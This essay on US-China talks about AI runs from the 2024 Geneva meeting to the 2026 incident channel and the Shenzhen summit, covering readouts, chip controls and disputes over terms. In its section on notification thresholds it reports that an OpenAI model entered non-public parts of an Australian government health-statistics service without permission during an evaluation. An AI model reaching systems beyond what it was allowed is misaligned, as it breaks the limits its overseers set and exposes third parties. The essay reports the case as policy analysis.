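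The American officials seem to have understood this. On the press call they separated "the technical risks of AI" from each side's "areas of concern", but Watson put safety and misuse together in one short paragraph. That may have hurt the talks. Some Chinese officials already suspected that American talk of safety was an excuse for restricting China's industry, and the readout would have given them some support for that view. The charge of misuse was also too vague for China to correct or disprove.

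There is more evidence that the readout's sentence did little damage. The Americans had announced on 10 May that they would raise China's use of AI, and the Chinese delegation still came and brought a complaint of its own. Both governments expressed satisfaction with the exchange, according to China-US Focus, and Washington supported China's UN resolution seven weeks later. Critics have blamed the talks' poor results on the delegations, the lack of leverage and the argument over chips, but not on this sentence.

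Leaving out the accusation would also have had drawbacks. Officials had promised to raise allies' concerns in Geneva, and on the day of the readout a bipartisan group of senators warned of a Chinese and Russian agenda of "censorship, repression, and surveillance". Watson's vague wording let the White House show allies and senators that it had confronted China, while letting Beijing ignore the accusation. But unless the US delegation was more specific in private, the Chinese delegation left Geneva without knowing which practices the United States wanted China to stop.

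## Did later American talks with China keep to the Geneva approach?

Later American talks with China mostly kept to the Geneva approach. Neither Biden nor Trump is known to have offered China relief from chip controls in return for promises about AI safety, and both wanted the two governments to tell each other their concerns. But both also pursued concrete results, which the officials in Geneva had said they were not seeking. Biden got a statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. In September 2026, Trump got an agreement to set up an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident.

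### The rest of Biden's term

Biden's officials never held the second round that Fick had said they wanted, and it is unclear whether they ever proposed a date to Beijing. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended the first round and said the Americans arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said in the same article that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". A second meeting on the same terms would probably have gone the same way.

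Biden and Xi then met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words that MacCarthy and Schonander quote. This was a deliverable, on a subject that American officials had declined to discuss with reporters before Geneva. The quoted words cover only the decision to use a weapon, which is narrower than some later descriptions. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* says the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would presumably include early-warning systems as well.

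MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the Lima statement was not really a bargain, because each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control and neither made its policy depend on the other's. In their view, the two governments negotiated when and where to say so. If that is right, Lima was closer to the Geneva approach than it looks, because each side was still describing its own policy. Unlike at Geneva, though, they did so jointly and in public, so either can now quote the words back at the other.

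Little connects Lima with Geneva, since work on the nuclear statement had apparently begun before the Geneva meeting. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI", which sounds like he was describing a first success rather than a follow-up. Five months after Lima, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, still rated the outcomes of the formal talks as modest.

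### Why Trump's officials came round to talking

During the transition, Sullivan told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He recalled that they "didn't seem particularly interested", because their view of AI was "far more laissez-faire".

Their view changed in the spring of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for the talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports a similar explanation from officials, who said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met the heads of large American banks about the banks' weaknesses and was worried enough afterward to recommend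 government reviews of future models. That probably helps explain why the Treasury, which was not listed in the Geneva delegation, later led the talks.

The idea of a channel was older. According to the same article, Xi and his foreign minister had seemed convinced at Woodside in 2023 that the two countries needed something like a hotline for AI emergencies. Watson's 2024 statement had ended with a reference to keeping communication open. The governments did not create a mechanism for this on either occasion.

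Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026, two years to the day after the Geneva talks. A few days earlier, a senior official had told reporters that the administration wanted to "open up a conversation" about a channel. Its form was "yet to be determined". After the summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

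After Guo's announcement, MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reported that the White House had not officially confirmed the dialogue. Bessent came close to confirming it, but he described a protocol on a particular danger, while Guo described a standing dialogue between governments. Hass warned in July that both sides would have to agree on an agenda before they met, because they had not done so in 2024.

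Bessent's focus also differed from that of the Geneva delegation. American officials had gone to Geneva intending to complain about the Chinese state's use of AI. By 2026 Bessent was emphasising terrorists, criminals and other groups that neither government controls, a much easier subject for two rivals to discuss. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who takes part in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that both countries clearly worried about such groups using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

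### New York and Washington in September

By July, Reuters' sources expected the first meeting before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, with Bessent leading the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Reuters that the two sides were unlikely to solve any major problem. He thought they would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

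US and Chinese officials met in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents, and the two sides did not discuss chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). When that report appeared the next day, Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

Xinhua's account, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), placed the AI discussion within a round of trade consultations. The Chinese commerce ministry did too. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He described the round's exchanges on trade as "candid, in-depth, and constructive", though China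 had left the word "candid" out of its account of the Geneva talks.

Moving AI into the trade talks brought Washington closer to Beijing's 2024 view of the subject. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China regarded the Geneva dialogue as part of a wider effort to steady relations, like earlier talks on climate. The Americans had seen it as a specialised channel for managing risk. The new arrangement poses a risk to the American position on chips, because tariffs are negotiable in the trade talks and it may be hard to keep export controls non-negotiable when the same officials discuss both.

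The summit itself seemed at first to have produced little on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which announced two results:

- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November
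- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, as reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Beijing still uses "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two results without the new term, and China's foreign ministry calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Perhaps Xi agreed to the term in conversation and his officials ignored it, or perhaps the White House mistook politeness for agreement.

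The two accounts agree more closely on substance than those of 2024 did. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits, a meeting in or by November, and an incident channel. China also said it would "exchange views", the phrase American officials had used before Geneva. Both governments referred to the "next" meeting or round, so they evidently counted New York as the first.

### A channel without procedures

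Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them. He also said the governments were setting up a direct way to warn each other quickly of a serious incident involving their models.

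A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. Berkowitz had raised some of the same doubts in September. China's public summary did not mention Bessent's two agenda items, so they may have been American hopes rather than an agreed plan.

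The missing threshold for giving notice matters most. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A case that EconoTimes also mentions shows how hard it is to set such a threshold. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American model had entered a foreign government's system without permission, but it did no known harm to China. An official in Washington could not determine from anything the two governments have published whether to notify China of such an incident.

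A further difficulty is that private companies build the most advanced models in the United States. Even with a fast line between the capitals, the US government can warn Beijing only of incidents it knows about, and a company may take weeks to report one.

The most specific published list of unsettled issues is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state media. The article cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two sides would take up specifics in November. It proposes that they first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. It also proposes giving more countries a voice.

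This is a change from Geneva, where the Chinese delegates had treated loss of control as an academic worry. Sullivan thinks Beijing's "level of urgency" has risen, and Edelman says he has heard Chinese participants admit that the technology is moving faster than their government can. One article does not establish official policy, however. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were ever as ignorant of the risks, or as uninterested in the most advanced AI, as they claimed.

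Some experts would start smaller. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could delay even those. MacCarthy and Schonander thought Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for this stage. In September the two governments accepted the mechanism, at least in principle, but announced no red lines.

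### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the next US-China dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November. A week later the Chinese news outlet Caixin published Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a photo caption that still described the dialogue as set for November. It is unclear whether the two sides met before the month ended.

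Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November in Shenzhen, where they were attending an Asia-Pacific summit. They talked for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) and also had trade and much else to cover. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (quoted in BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*).

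Bessent claimed considerably more, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations, and the difference could cover most of what an army does with AI.

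The Chinese account does not confirm the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. It does not report either leader mentioning military decisions. Xi's wording is broad enough to include them, and he may have said more in private, but for now the evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's description. The Lima statement is stronger evidence of agreement because both presidents affirmed the same words.

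### Geneva and the 2026 talks compared

| | Geneva, May 2024 | Talks from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury |
| Stated purpose | Exchanging views on the risks and safety of advanced AI | Exchanging views on risks and benefits, and warning of incidents |
| Results sought | None | An incident channel and further meetings |
| Chip controls | Not negotiable, though China complained about them | Kept out of the New York talks |
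| American name for the technology | Artificial intelligence | Super intelligence |
| Public accusation of misuse | Yes, in the readout | Not in reports of the fact sheet, though Bessent criticised Chinese models in November |

The policy on chips changed least. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. This closely resembles the policy Chhabra described for the Biden years. The administration still allowed some sales, and Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which AsiaOne describes as Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Nothing in his account suggests that China had promised anything on AI safety in return.

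Exchanging information about tests is a smaller change than it first appears, because the Americans had already planned to describe their own safety tests in Geneva. Bessent added a plan to discuss pre-deployment checks as part of a continuing dialogue. The incident channel is still a form of risk communication, but it is newer and more demanding. It would require either government to report a failure promptly, even an embarrassing one, whereas Geneva had required officials only to describe their policies.

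Washington also seems to have kept its accusations out of its accounts of the talks. Berkowitz mentions no charge of misuse in the September fact sheet, and in its own readout that month China referred to preventing misuse and abuse jointly. The accusations continued elsewhere. In April 2026 the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models, without accusing Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent warned of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He was more specific than Watson had been, but he did not say that the Chinese government was using the models.
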